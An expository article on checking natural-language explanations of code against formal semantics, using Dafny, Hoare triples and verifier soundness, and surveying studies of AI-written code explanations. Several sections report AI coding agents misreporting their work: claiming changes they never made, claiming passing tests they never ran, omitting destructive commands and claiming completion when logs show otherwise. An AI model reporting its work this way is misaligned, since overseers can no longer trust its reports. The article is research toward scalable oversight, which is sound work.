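# Checking natural language explanations of programs against their formal semantics

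## What checking a statement about a program involves

An explanation of a program is a statement in ordinary language about what the program does. People have long written such statements as comments and manuals, and AI systems that write code now produce them too. Unlike most prose, an explanation of a program can be right or wrong in a mathematically exact sense, because a programming language can have a *formal semantics*, a mathematical definition of what every program in the language does when run. A *verifier* is software that uses this definition to try to prove that a program satisfies a formal statement. It can sometimes prove the statement for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Verifiers accept only formal statements, so checking an English explanation also requires translating it into one.

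Checking explanations of programs has become a practical concern because people read less of the code they use. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes programmers moving from author to supervisor, and sometimes to mere consumer, as they accept AI-written code with little or no review. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided, for instance by giving part of the checking to a machine. A supervisor who does not read the code decides whether to approve it based on the explanation, so if the explanation is false, the program they think they are approving is different from the one that will run.

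### The array-maximum program

The running example is a method that scans an array of integers from left to right and returns the maximum. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Suppose an AI system wrote the method and added this explanation: "Given a non-empty array, returns its largest element and does not change the array."

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
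  requires a.Length > 0                                  // non-empty
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m    // upper bound
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m     // membership
  ensures a[..] == old(a[..])                            // unchanged
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
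    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which the caller must make true before the method runs. Each `ensures` line is a *postcondition*, which must hold when the method returns. Together these lines form a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. A specification attached to a single method is called a *contract*. Array positions count from 0, `==>` means "implies", `a[..]` means the whole contents of the array, and `old` refers to the state before the method ran.

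This contract holds four *formal claims*, pieces of the explanation in a language that a verifier can read.

| Name | Words in the explanation | Meaning of the formal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty | "Given a non-empty array" | The array has at least one element |
| Upper bound | "largest" | No element exceeds the result |
| Membership | "element" | The result is an element of the array |
| Unchanged | "does not change the array" | The contents afterwards equal the contents before |

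The phrase "largest element" becomes two separate formulas. The claim that the array is non-empty differs from the others because it is an assumption about the caller. It is still needed, because Dafny requires a proof that every array access is within bounds and would reject `m := a[0]` without the precondition. The claim that the array is unchanged is technically redundant. According to course notes from the University of Iowa, a Dafny method that changes an array parameter must declare `modifies a`, and this method has no such line. The explicit formula stays because the explanation includes that claim.

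### Hoare triples and the semantics beneath them

The standard notation for a claim of this sort is the *Hoare triple*, {P} C {Q}. It means that if condition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, condition Q holds afterwards. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) put the braces around the program instead. In the example, P is the non-empty claim, C is the body of the method, and Q is the conjunction of the other three claims.

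A Hoare triple covers only runs in which C finishes. Hoare's example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with r at x and q at 0, and as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved, without any precondition, that x = r + y × q and r < y when the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop never ends, but the triple is still true because there is no final state to contradict it. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee *partial correctness*; *total correctness* also requires that the program terminates. Dafny usually proves total correctness, by finding a quantity that shrinks on every pass through the loop and cannot fall below zero. In `Max`, that quantity is `a.Length - i`.

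Whether a triple is true depends on the formal semantics. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) defines a semantics for part of Dafny as an interpreter written in logic. The interpreter is a function that takes a statement and a state and returns a new state and a result. The state holds the local variables, the memory where arrays live, and a counter that decreases so that the function itself always ends. For a `while` loop, the function evaluates the condition. If it is true, the body runs and the same rule applies to the resulting state; if it is false, execution continues after the loop. On the array [3, 7, 5], `Max` starts with m = 3 and i = 1, moves to m = 7 and i = 2, then to m = 7 and i = 3, and stops. The upper-bound claim means that, from every starting state with a non-empty array, this function produces a final state in which m is at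 least as large as each element.

Such definitions involve choices, and a claim can be true under one choice and false under another. The Dafny reference allows a newly created array to contain arbitrary values, whereas Nezamabadi and colleagues fill it with a default value to keep their definition simple. The claim "A new array starts out filled with the default value" can therefore be proved in their semantics, but the Dafny reference does not guarantee it. Hoare had already observed the same problem in arithmetic. When a sum is too large for the machine, the program may halt, the result may be set to the largest number, or it may wrap round to zero, and a proof that relies on one of these behaviours holds only on machines that behave that way.

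### Loop invariants, and what the verifier does

Running `Max` on [3, 7, 5] checks the statement for that array only. A proof that covers all arrays needs a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true when execution reaches the loop and true again after every pass. The invariants in the listing mean that m is the largest of the first i elements. The proof has three parts.

1. **Entry.** At the start i is 1 and m is `a[0]`. Only one element lies below position 1, and m equals it.
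2. **Preservation.** Suppose m is the largest of the first i elements and the loop has not finished. If `a[i]` is greater than m, then m takes that value, which also exceeds everything before it. Otherwise m stays as it is and already bounds `a[i]`. Either way m is now the largest of the first i + 1 elements, and i goes up by one.
3. **Exit.** The loop stops when `i < a.Length` is false. Since i never exceeds `a.Length`, the two are equal, and putting `a.Length` in place of i turns the invariants into the upper-bound and membership claims.

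Hoare's rule for loops is the general form of this. It lets us infer {P} while B do S {¬B ∧ P} from {P ∧ B} S {P}, where P is the invariant, B is the loop condition and S is the body.

Dafny automates this reasoning using the *weakest precondition*, wp(C, Q), which is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees C terminates with Q true. For an assignment, substitution gives this condition. For example, `a[i] <= m` holds after `m := a[i]` exactly when `a[i] <= a[i]` held before, which is always. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) explains that Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, which computes the weakest precondition and produces the formula P ⇒ wp(C, Q). A solver, usually Z3, then looks for values that make the formula false. The program passes if the solver proves that there are none.

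A program that fails verification may still be correct. Deleting the upper-bound invariant from `Max` does not change how the code behaves, but Dafny then reports an error because nothing connects the loop to the postcondition. According to the tutorial on the Dafny website, the two main causes of such errors are a mismatch between the code and its specification and a prover too weak to show that they match, and it can be difficult to tell which is responsible. A verifier can therefore prove a claim, refute it, or fail to decide, and a failure to decide is weak evidence against an explanation.

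### Soundness and the trusted base

A verifier is *sound* if every claim it proves is true. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, model a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and an assertion, always halts, and returns either "true" or "don't know". Soundness restricts only the "true" answers, so a verifier that always returned "don't know" would be sound. Soundness is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that a verifier is useful.

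Nezamabadi and colleagues proved that the part of their verifier that generates the formulas is sound. They showed that if every method's precondition implies the weakest precondition of its body, then every method meets its specification when it starts in a state that satisfies its precondition. The theorem covers a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and recursive calls. The verifier that ordinary users run has no such theorem, and researchers have found soundness bugs in both it and the Dafny compiler.

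This is why people who work on verification keep track of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for a verified result to be reliable. For `Max`, it includes the translation into Boogie, Boogie itself, Z3, the semantics and the compiler. When a solver such as Z3 finds a solution, it can print the solution for inspection. But verifying a program depends on the solver reporting that no solution exists, and then there is nothing to inspect. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) documents cases in which Z3 and other solvers wrongly reported this. It proposes accepting the answer only with a *certificate*, a proof that a small independent program can check, and listing in a manifest whatever must still be trusted.

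Small checkers have bugs too. The proof assistant Lean checks every proof with a small *kernel*, and its developers fixed two soundness bugs in that kernel within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, release notes of 22 July 2026), and Ramana Kumar found the other (Lean, release notes of 28 July 2026). Either bug would have let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of a false theorem.

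The specification is also part of the trusted base, and better solvers or kernels don't make it more likely to be correct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for a family of cryptographic proofs, observes that a proof of a misstated or *vacuous* (empty) theorem passes the kernel but establishes nothing. In Philipp's system, tools stop AI agents from changing a specification after a person has reviewed it, though Philipp concedes that this can lock in a wrong specification as easily as a right one.

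### Faithful, true, complete

With an explanation, the specification comes out of somebody's English, and a check then has three questions to answer:

- Is each formal claim *faithful*, meaning the same as the sentence behind it?
- Is it *true* of the program, on every input that the precondition permits?
- Are the claims together *complete*, ruling out the programs that a reader would consider importantly different?

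For `Max` the answers are yes, and a short proof shows that the explanation is complete about the result. Suppose two numbers m and m′ both satisfy the upper-bound and membership claims for the same array. Since m′ is an element, m′ ≤ m, and since m is an element, m ≤ m′, so they are equal. The claims therefore leave only one possible return value. Unlike truth, however, completeness depends on the reader. The claims leave open how long the method takes and in which direction it scans, so the explanation is incomplete for someone who must guarantee a response within a millisecond.

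Each of the three can fail while the other two hold.

A translation can be **true and complete but unfaithful** to the explanation. Suppose the explanation reads "returns its *smallest* element", and a translator who has looked at the code writes the same four formulas as before. The verifier proves them all, and they determine the result exactly, but the English that the supervisor reads is wrong. A formula can also be weaker than its sentence, which is harder to notice. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a request to sort a list, formalized as "the output is in increasing order", which a program can satisfy by returning an empty list. Their test set has 182 Dafny examples in which the contract and the English description disagree, and all of them pass the verifier.

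**Untrue, but faithful and complete.** In this case the explanation and the contract are unchanged, but the code starts with `m := 0` and scans from position 0. This common mistake gives the right answer for any array that contains a number greater than or equal to zero, but for [−4, −2] it returns 0. The upper-bound claim holds because neither element exceeds 0, but the membership claim fails because 0 is not in the array. Checking each claim separately traces the error in the explanation to the word "element".

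**An explanation can be faithful and true but incomplete.** Suppose the explanation of `Max` is "Given a non-empty array, returns a number no smaller than any element and does not change the array." Every part of this is true of `Max` and easy to translate, but it is equally true of a method that returns the maximum plus a thousand. People miss such gaps even when they look for them. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers labelled a contract for finding the common elements of two arrays "strong", even though an empty result satisfies it.

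The claims also depend on one another. In Dafny, a postcondition refers to the array as it is when the method returns. Without the fourth claim, that the array is unchanged, and with `modifies a` added, a method could overwrite every element with 0, return 0, and satisfy both remaining postconditions, because no element exceeds 0 and 0 is an element. "Its largest element" referred to the array that the caller supplied, and the formulas for upper bound and membership express that meaning only in combination with the fourth claim. Checking each sentence only against its own formula would not reveal this dependence.

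### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given claim about any given program is true. In terms of programs, the theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has such a property.

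To see why, suppose an algorithm could decide, for every program, whether it always terminates and satisfies the array-maximum claims. Given any program p and input x, we can build a new program that runs p on x, discards the result, and then does what `Max` does. The new program always terminates and satisfies the claims exactly when p halts on x, so the algorithm could decide whether p halts on x. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

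The theorem applies to a general method that must always answer yes or no. Rice remarked in the same paper that special methods will exist for particular functions. A verifier can avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes answering "don't know", but Cousot and colleagues showed that a sound verifier can prove every true assertion only if the assertions are trivial, meaning that each holds of all programs or of none. Any sound verifier for claims like the ones about `Max` must therefore answer "don't know" for some programs that satisfy them.

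A supplied proof can also be checked without the unbounded search that finding one may take. A proof is a finite text in which each line must match an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Hoare pointed out that conformity to the assignment axiom is a matter of pattern, which is easy to check for any finite text. The invariants in `Max` are a partial proof. They contain the idea that somebody had to find, but Z3 must still search for the remaining steps and may fail to find them. A full proof removes the need for that search. Whoever wrote the explanation, including an AI system, can be given the task of finding the proof. If the checker rejects the proof, that does not settle whether the claim is true.

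## How AI explanations misdescribe code

The explanation of `Max` is one sentence about one short method. AI systems that work on large programs write longer texts, which often also describe a change to the code or the work behind the change. Researchers have started to count the mistakes that a checker would have to catch in these texts.

### Descriptions that do not match the change

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a *pull request*, which combines the changed lines with a written description for the reviewer. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests that five AI coding agents had opened in public projects. They gave each description a similarity score between 0 and 1:

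score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type term is high if the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. The task-type term compares the description's wording with the request's label, such as "bug fix". Two of the researchers labelled 600 requests by hand, and the team set the cut-off at 0.61, where the score agreed best with their labels.

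In total, 406 descriptions (1.7%) scored below the cut-off. GitHub Copilot had the highest rate at 8.7%, followed by Cursor at 4.5%, Claude Code at 0.9%, OpenAI Codex at 0.8% and Devin at 0.4%. The Claude Code figure is based on two descriptions out of 220.

The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the agent described changes it had not made, in 22.0% it understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. The researchers had used the score to select many of the requests they read, so these proportions are skewed towards mismatches that the score can detect.

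The 1.7% figure is a weak estimate of how often AI explanations are false, because the score doesn't depend on what the code does. If a pull request added `Max` and its description said that it returns the *smallest* element, it would score the same as a correct description. Compared with the hand labels, the score had a precision of 0.742, so about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 0.548, so it missed almost half of the descriptions that the annotators considered misaligned. Partial mismatches counted as aligned. Gong and colleagues call the score a heuristic proxy that may miss subtle errors.

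Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the low-scoring requests and 80.0% of the rest, but this does not show that bad descriptions cause rejection. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 low-scoring descriptions, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those requests. Without Copilot, the study's per-agent figures give acceptance rates of about 62% and 82%, a much smaller gap. Some of the requests may also have been unfinished. The paper advises reviewers to check that a request contains changes and to look for markers such as "[WIP]", meaning work in progress. An abandoned request is likely to have a poor description, and reviewers would reject it however well it was described. A regression that controlled for the agent, the task type and the size of the change still found an association, but it did not control for whether the agent had finished the job.

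### Reports on the agent's own work

People who read agents' reports closely find far more errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with records of what each agent had done. In 162 reports (37.2%), the records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of reports containing a false claim may be lower.

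They also examined 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. The rest misreported observations, misattributed evidence or gave faulty technical explanations. In one case, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program needed them. But the new code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, and the same errors came back.

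A verifier could in principle refute that claim, because it concerns what the program does when run. "I ran the tests and they passed" describes a past event, so checking it requires the agent's command log rather than the program's semantics. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' claims with their logs for 14 configurations of coding agents, with 18 runs each. It counted runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or wrote almost nothing about its edits. Most configurations never did any of these, but Gemini CLI did in five runs and Claude Code in two.

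The errors tend to make the agent's work look better than it is. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested how well AI agents build other agents and compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. A proof can go out of date in the same way, so a checker has to verify the exact version that people will use.

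Reports also leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that reports mention about one action in eleven.

### Errors about what the code does

In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions about C++ code. They sorted its mistakes about program behaviour into three kinds before building a formal check for them.

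**Wrong assumptions about semantics.** One function searches a string from position `start`, looping while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. In several runs the agent judged the access `str[i]` safe, reasoning that `i < len` keeps `i` inside the string. But C++ evaluates `&&` from left to right, so the program reads `str[i]` before it compares `i` with `len`. If `start` is beyond the end of the string, the first read is out of bounds. The agent's error was only about evaluation order, which a formal semantics defines exactly. In other runs the agent analysed the same loop correctly.

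**Missed cases.** Another function returns `x[index]` if `index < len`, and 0 otherwise. The agent wrote that the comparison prevents out-of-bounds access. It does for indexes that are too large, but −1 is also less than `len`, and `x[-1]` reads memory before the array. The pointer `x` could also be null. Solvers are well suited to finding this kind of error, and one could find −1 as a counterexample here.

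**Invented library behaviour.** The researchers showed the agent two code fragments that differed in one condition, which used `session_input.has_value()` in one fragment and `IsEmpty(session_input)` in the other. The agent declared the fragments equivalent because functions with these names are opposites by C++ convention. The actual functions could behave differently, and the agent still got the answer wrong when the researchers supplied their definitions. A verifier can't determine whether the fragments are equivalent from the fragments alone either. It needs the code of both functions or a contract for each, and any unproved contract becomes part of the trusted base.

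Names and commented-out code can mislead AI systems in ordinary summaries too. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) describes a Java method called `getJobID` that ignores its input and returns −1. An AI model summarized it as connecting to a database and looking up the job. Another model took a program's input format from a commented-out line that no longer applied.

In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check 300 summaries that Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4 had written of real Python and Java functions. Of the errors they found, 35% concerned what the code does, often because the model had misread another function that the code calls. A further 33% were irrelevant or ungrounded statements, such as a purpose that nothing in the code confirms. Wrong types made up 15% and wrong names 14%. A compiler has the information to catch many wrong names and types.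 A statement about purpose may have no formal counterpart, and a checker can then only mark it as unchecked.

### How often explanations are wrong

Measured error rates run from zero to 69%, largely because researchers have counted different things in different material.

The highest error rate comes from Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*. Their annotators judged 1,756 explanations from three bug-repair systems, using the developer's own fix for comparison. Explaining a repair requires diagnosing the bug, which is harder than describing what code does. The models were also old. Two systems used CodeLlama 13B, from 2023, and the third used GPT-4o, from 2024. The GPT-4o system did best, but 57.1% of its explanations were wrong. In one case, a system blamed a return statement that was usually correct, when the real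 problem was that the returned value could be null. Its patch was also wrong, although it passed every available test.

At the other extreme, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) had deepseek-chat work out, step by step, what short Python programs print, then turned its reasoning into small formal claims and compared these with the program's structure or with a recorded run. The model made no errors about structure and few about particular values, such as the length of a list. A checker for the structural claims would have had nothing to correct, although a supervisor could easily read these programs unaided.

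Two other studies used larger projects or open questions. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) had an AI system list the requirements that two existing projects fulfil, and a person checked the list against the code. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) put 15 questions about code to models including o3 and Grok 4 and counted answers that contained invented information.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share with an error |
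|---|---|---|
| Nguyen Tung and colleagues | Explanations of bug repairs | 1,217 of 1,756 (69.3%) |
| *RubberDuckBench* | Answers to questions about code | 58.3% on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Agents' work reports | 162 of 435 (37.2%) |
| Maharaj and colleagues | Summaries of Java code | 130 of 411 (31.6%) |
| *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* | Requirements listed as implemented | 7 of 114 (6.1%) |
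| Maharaj and colleagues | Descriptions of single code elements | 303 of 9,933 (3.1%) |
| *Trusting the Tool* | Claims about values in a particular run | 3.0% and 0.4% on two test sets |
| *Trusting the Tool* | Claims about program structure | 0 of 337 |

The two rows from Maharaj and colleagues describe the same summaries. Each summary contained about 24 descriptions of variables, functions and other code elements. Only 3% of the descriptions were wrong, but almost a third of the summaries contained at least one error. If the errors had been independent, that share would have been 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so errors clustered in some summaries. A supervisor who relies on the whole text needs the rate per summary, because one false sentence can change the decision. The rate per description applies to a checker that examines one claim at a time. Most of those claims will be true, so even a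 small tendency to reject true claims would produce many false alarms.

### Earlier tools for checking comments

People wrote false descriptions of code long before AI systems did. In *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) present what they describe as the first tool to check comments against code automatically. It covered comments about function calls and about locks, which stop different parts of a program from interfering with each other's data. The tool matched comments to 12 templates, such as the rule that a caller must hold a certain lock before entering a certain function. It then looked for violations by tracing possible paths through the code without running it.

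Tan and colleagues' tool extracted 1,832 rules from comments in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, and reported 98 conflicts between comments and code. The researchers judged 60 of these to be real, of which 33 were bugs in the code and 27 were bad comments. Developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 by publication. A conflict alone does not show whether the code or the comment is wrong, so the tool counted how often the rest of the program obeyed the rule. If the share was above a threshold, such as 80%, it treated the violation as a likely bug. Otherwise it flagged the comment as the likely error. Tan and colleagues left out comments that explain what a piece of code does, because they expected these to agree with the code beside them. Most AI-written explanations are comments of this explanatory kind.

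Five years later, *@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) ran the code instead. It read Javadoc, the standard format for documenting Java methods, and extracted statements about what a method does when it receives `null`, Java's value for a missing object. If a word such as "not" or "never" appeared within three words of "null", the tool inferred that the method should throw an exception, Java's way of signalling an error. It then generated random tests and compared the results with the inferred properties. Across seven projects, it inferred 2,479 properties and tested 433 of them, finding 29 real inconsistencies and raising 39 false alarms.

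Some of the false alarms came from misreading the English. One comment explained what a filter would do "if non-null", and the tool interpreted "non" as forbidding null. Even a correctly parsed phrase could be ambiguous. "Must not be null" may mean that the method throws an exception when it receives null, which is a postcondition that a test can check. It may also mean that callers must never pass null, which is a precondition that leaves the method's behavior unspecified if they do. The team chose the first reading because, in their experience with such comments, it matched what the developers meant. They noted that it might not suit applications whose methods rely more on callers to pass valid arguments.

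## Translating an explanation into formal claims

Early comment checkers could translate only sentences that fitted a template or contained a keyword. A language model can turn almost any sentence into a formula, but the formula may not mean what the sentence means. The verifier can't detect the mismatch, because it receives only the formula. Errors are easier to find if the translation proceeds in small, recorded steps.

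### From sentence to formula

The explanation of `Max` was "Given a non-empty array, returns its largest element and does not change the array." The translator first splits this into assertions that can be true or false separately. *AfterVibe* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar task, in which a language model extracts checks from the record of a coding session. Each check must be a yes/no question that cites its evidence, and the prompt forbids vague questions such as "Does the code work correctly?" For `Max`, one question would be "Is the result at least as large as every element?", citing the word "largest". If that claim later fails, the reader can see which word of the explanation may be wrong. Splitting can also separate an assertion from its conditions. "Given a non-empty array" applies to everything after it, so the translator has to include that condition in each assertion.

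The next step, *grounding*, matches the explanation's words to parts of the program. In `Max`, "array" and "its" refer to the parameter `a`, "returns" refers to `m`, and "element" refers to `a[k]` for some position k. "Largest" refers to the ordering `<=` on integers. If the array held words instead of numbers, "largest" would be ambiguous, since it could mean the longest word or the last in alphabetical order.

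Grounding fails when the translator does not know what the program contains. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, found that models tended to refer to nonexistent code unless the prompt listed the available functions and variables. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, go further and restrict the vocabulary. Their tool, Monty, translates single sentences about Java methods into formulas that can use only ordinary logic and arithmetic, the method's inputs and result, and the class's *observer methods*, which return information about an object without changing it. For a list, these include `size` and `get`.

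The translator then picks a formal language and writes the claim in it. For `Max`, a Dafny contract is the natural choice because the claims cover every non-empty array and the code is already in Dafny. Software can check that the formula is well formed. The table shows four failed attempts at the upper-bound claim.

| Attempt | What happens |
|---|---|
| `forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m)` | The parser rejects the extra parenthesis |
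| `a <= m` | The type checker rejects a comparison between an array and a number |
| `forall k :: 0 <= k <= a.Length ==> a[k] <= m` | Dafny reports that `a[k]` may lie outside the array |
| `forall k :: 0 < k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m` | Dafny accepts the formula and proves it |

The last formula skips position 0. Together with the membership claim, it would allow a method to return 2 for the array [9, 2]. Parsing and type-checking cannot catch this error, because the formula is well-formed and well-typed but has a different meaning from the explanation.

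Liu and colleagues describe similar errors in Java. The candidate formulas were meant to express that, after an insertion at a valid index, the list holds the new element at that index. One had an extra parenthesis, which the compiler caught. Another crashed when the new element was `null`, which random testing exposed. A third excluded the position just after the last element from the valid indices, although Java allows insertion there.

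### Choosing a formal language

Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for translating what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. He arranges the options from partial to complete: tests, assertions that run with the program, contracts for a verifier to prove, and specialized languages from which a tool generates correct code. All but the last apply to explanations, which describe code that already exists. "Returns its largest element" could become the test `Max([3, 7, 5]) == 7`, a runtime assertion, or the Dafny contract. The test is the easiest to read but covers only one array.

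Some sentences need a different kind of language altogether.

| Language | What it can express | How a tool checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable assertions | Conditions on the values at one point in a run | Runs the program and evaluates the condition | "The list is sorted at this point" |
| Contracts | What holds before and after every permitted call | Looks for a proof | "Returns the largest element" |
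| Logic facts | Relations between parts of the code | Applies rules to derive conclusions | "`c` is a copy of `a`" |
| Temporal logic | The order of events in a run, even an endless one | Examines the possible sequences of states | "Every request eventually gets a reply" |

Assertions suit explanations that go through a program step by step, because they can be placed between the steps. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a program that merges overlapping intervals. The description said to sort the intervals before merging, which requires sorting by start point, but the program sorted them by end point. Both orders fit the description, whereas an assertion has to specify one. The assertion that the intervals are sorted by start point fails on [10, 20] and [1, 100].

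How much of the proof a person must write depends on the language of the contract. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, with Lean. In Dafny and Verus, a solver does most of the proof search, and the programmer adds hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the programmer builds the proof from commands called tactics. Lean can express a wider range of mathematics, but a claim about a program remains unchecked until somebody supplies the proof.

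Sistla and colleagues used logic facts to check their agent's explanations of C++ code. Their example program sets `a` to 0 and `d` to 2, copies `a` into `c`, and calls a function that should receive only zeros, first with `d` and then with `c`. A language model turns the explanation into facts such as "`d` is non-zero" and "`c` is a copy of `a`". A rule engine combines these facts and derives that the call with `d` is unsafe. The method validated 13 of 20 explanations of uninitialized-variable errors and caught 6 of 8 wrong verdicts about whether two programs were equivalent. However, it tested only whether the agent's verdict followed from its own facts. They left checking those facts against the code to future work, so an explanation that is consistent but false would pass.

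*Linear temporal logic* adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A Hoare triple constrains only the final state, so it is of little use for specifying a server that is meant to run forever. Temporal logic can express the sentence about requests as "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a reply". Grounding is harder here, since "request" and "reply" are events and may not correspond to any one variable. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives the model a definition in words of each such event, which helps it write the formula but does not connect the event to a line of code. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) asks models to explain which phrase of a requirement each part of the formula came from, so a reviewer can compare them piece by piece.

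### Restricting the English

A designer can restrict the English so that fixed rules can translate it, instead of letting a model translate freely. Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, do this inside the proof assistant Lean, following their earlier *Natural Language Specifications in Proof Assistants* (2022). A word list gives every word a grammatical role and a meaning. In "four is even", "four" is a noun phrase meaning the number 4, and "even" is an adjective meaning a property of numbers. "Is" takes an adjective on its right and a noun phrase on its left and applies the adjective's meaning to the noun phrase's, which gives the formula `even 4`.

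With a fixed grammar and word list, the translation is deterministic, and Lean records how it interpreted each word. If a word is missing from the list, Lean reports an error. A definition can still be wrong. For example, Gordon and Matskevich point out that somebody could define "monotone" so that it holds for every function, which would make claims containing the word vacuous. But a reviewer has to check the definition of "monotone" only once, whereas each free translation by a language model needs a new review.

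The researchers tested the method on ten specifications from a textbook on verifying functional algorithms, in chapters on sorting and multisets (collections that can contain repeats). The textbook gave English versions of seven. The parser accepted four of these word for word, but three needed rewording. For example, "Insertion maintains sortedness" became "insertion of any natural maintains sortedness". The researchers wrote the English for the other three specifications themselves. Rewording sentences is a nuisance for people, but an AI system could rephrase its explanation until the parser accepted it.

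*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a restricted language for writing formal queries that users can read and confirm. Its tool, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. A user might ask to copy a file from one path to another, which in Ansible could mean copying within the remote machine or between it and the machine that controls it. The formal query names the machine as well as the path, as in `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The user then confirms the query, because only they know what they meant. A hand-built database supplies technical details, so the user can write "numpy" without knowing that Debian calls the package `python3-numpy`.

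On 1,260 AI-written programs for 21 tasks, Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. The researchers wrote the queries by hand and did not test whether users notice an incorrect query, so these figures measure the verifier, not the translation. Of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 61 would have worked under extra assumptions, such as a particular user account already existing. Astrogator can list these assumptions for the user to judge.

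If an AI system wrote its explanations in a language like this, the supervisor and the verifier would work from the same text, so there would be no separate translation to get wrong. However, Councilman and colleagues expect their approach to work best in narrow domains. For a general language such as Python, they think a readable query language would either leave out much of what programs do or fill up with low-level detail.

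A supervisor can also settle the meaning of free English by judging examples. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", the user judges whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and concerned requests, but the same kind of question could settle what a sentence in an explanation means.

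### How well language models formalize

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues used a method called nl2postcond, in which language models write postconditions, but not preconditions, from descriptions of code. According to Lahiri, a co-author, the postconditions caught one in eight bugs in a large collection of real bugs from Java projects.

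Richter and Wehrheim give an example of what goes wrong when a formal claim omits a precondition. A function returns the largest prime factor of n, and its documentation requires n to be greater than 1 and not prime. The postcondition from nl2postcond required the result to be a prime that divides n, without assuming that n is greater than 1. CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break assertions in Python code, then reported a bug for n = 1, although the function was correct. An explanation checker that dropped an assumption in this way would reject a true explanation.

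In one study, three models wrote ten contracts for each of 164 Python problems. A contract counted as sound if CrossHair found no violation on a correct program within 60 seconds, which is weaker than a proof. With the nl2postcond prompt, only 13.0% of GPT-5's contracts were sound, compared with 81.1% when the prompt also asked for preconditions. Ordinary tests missed the problem because they used only permitted inputs, and 86.6% of the contracts from the nl2postcond prompt passed them. Most of the improvement came from asking for preconditions. When the researchers supplied the correct precondition in both conditions, the gap shrank to about ten percentage points.

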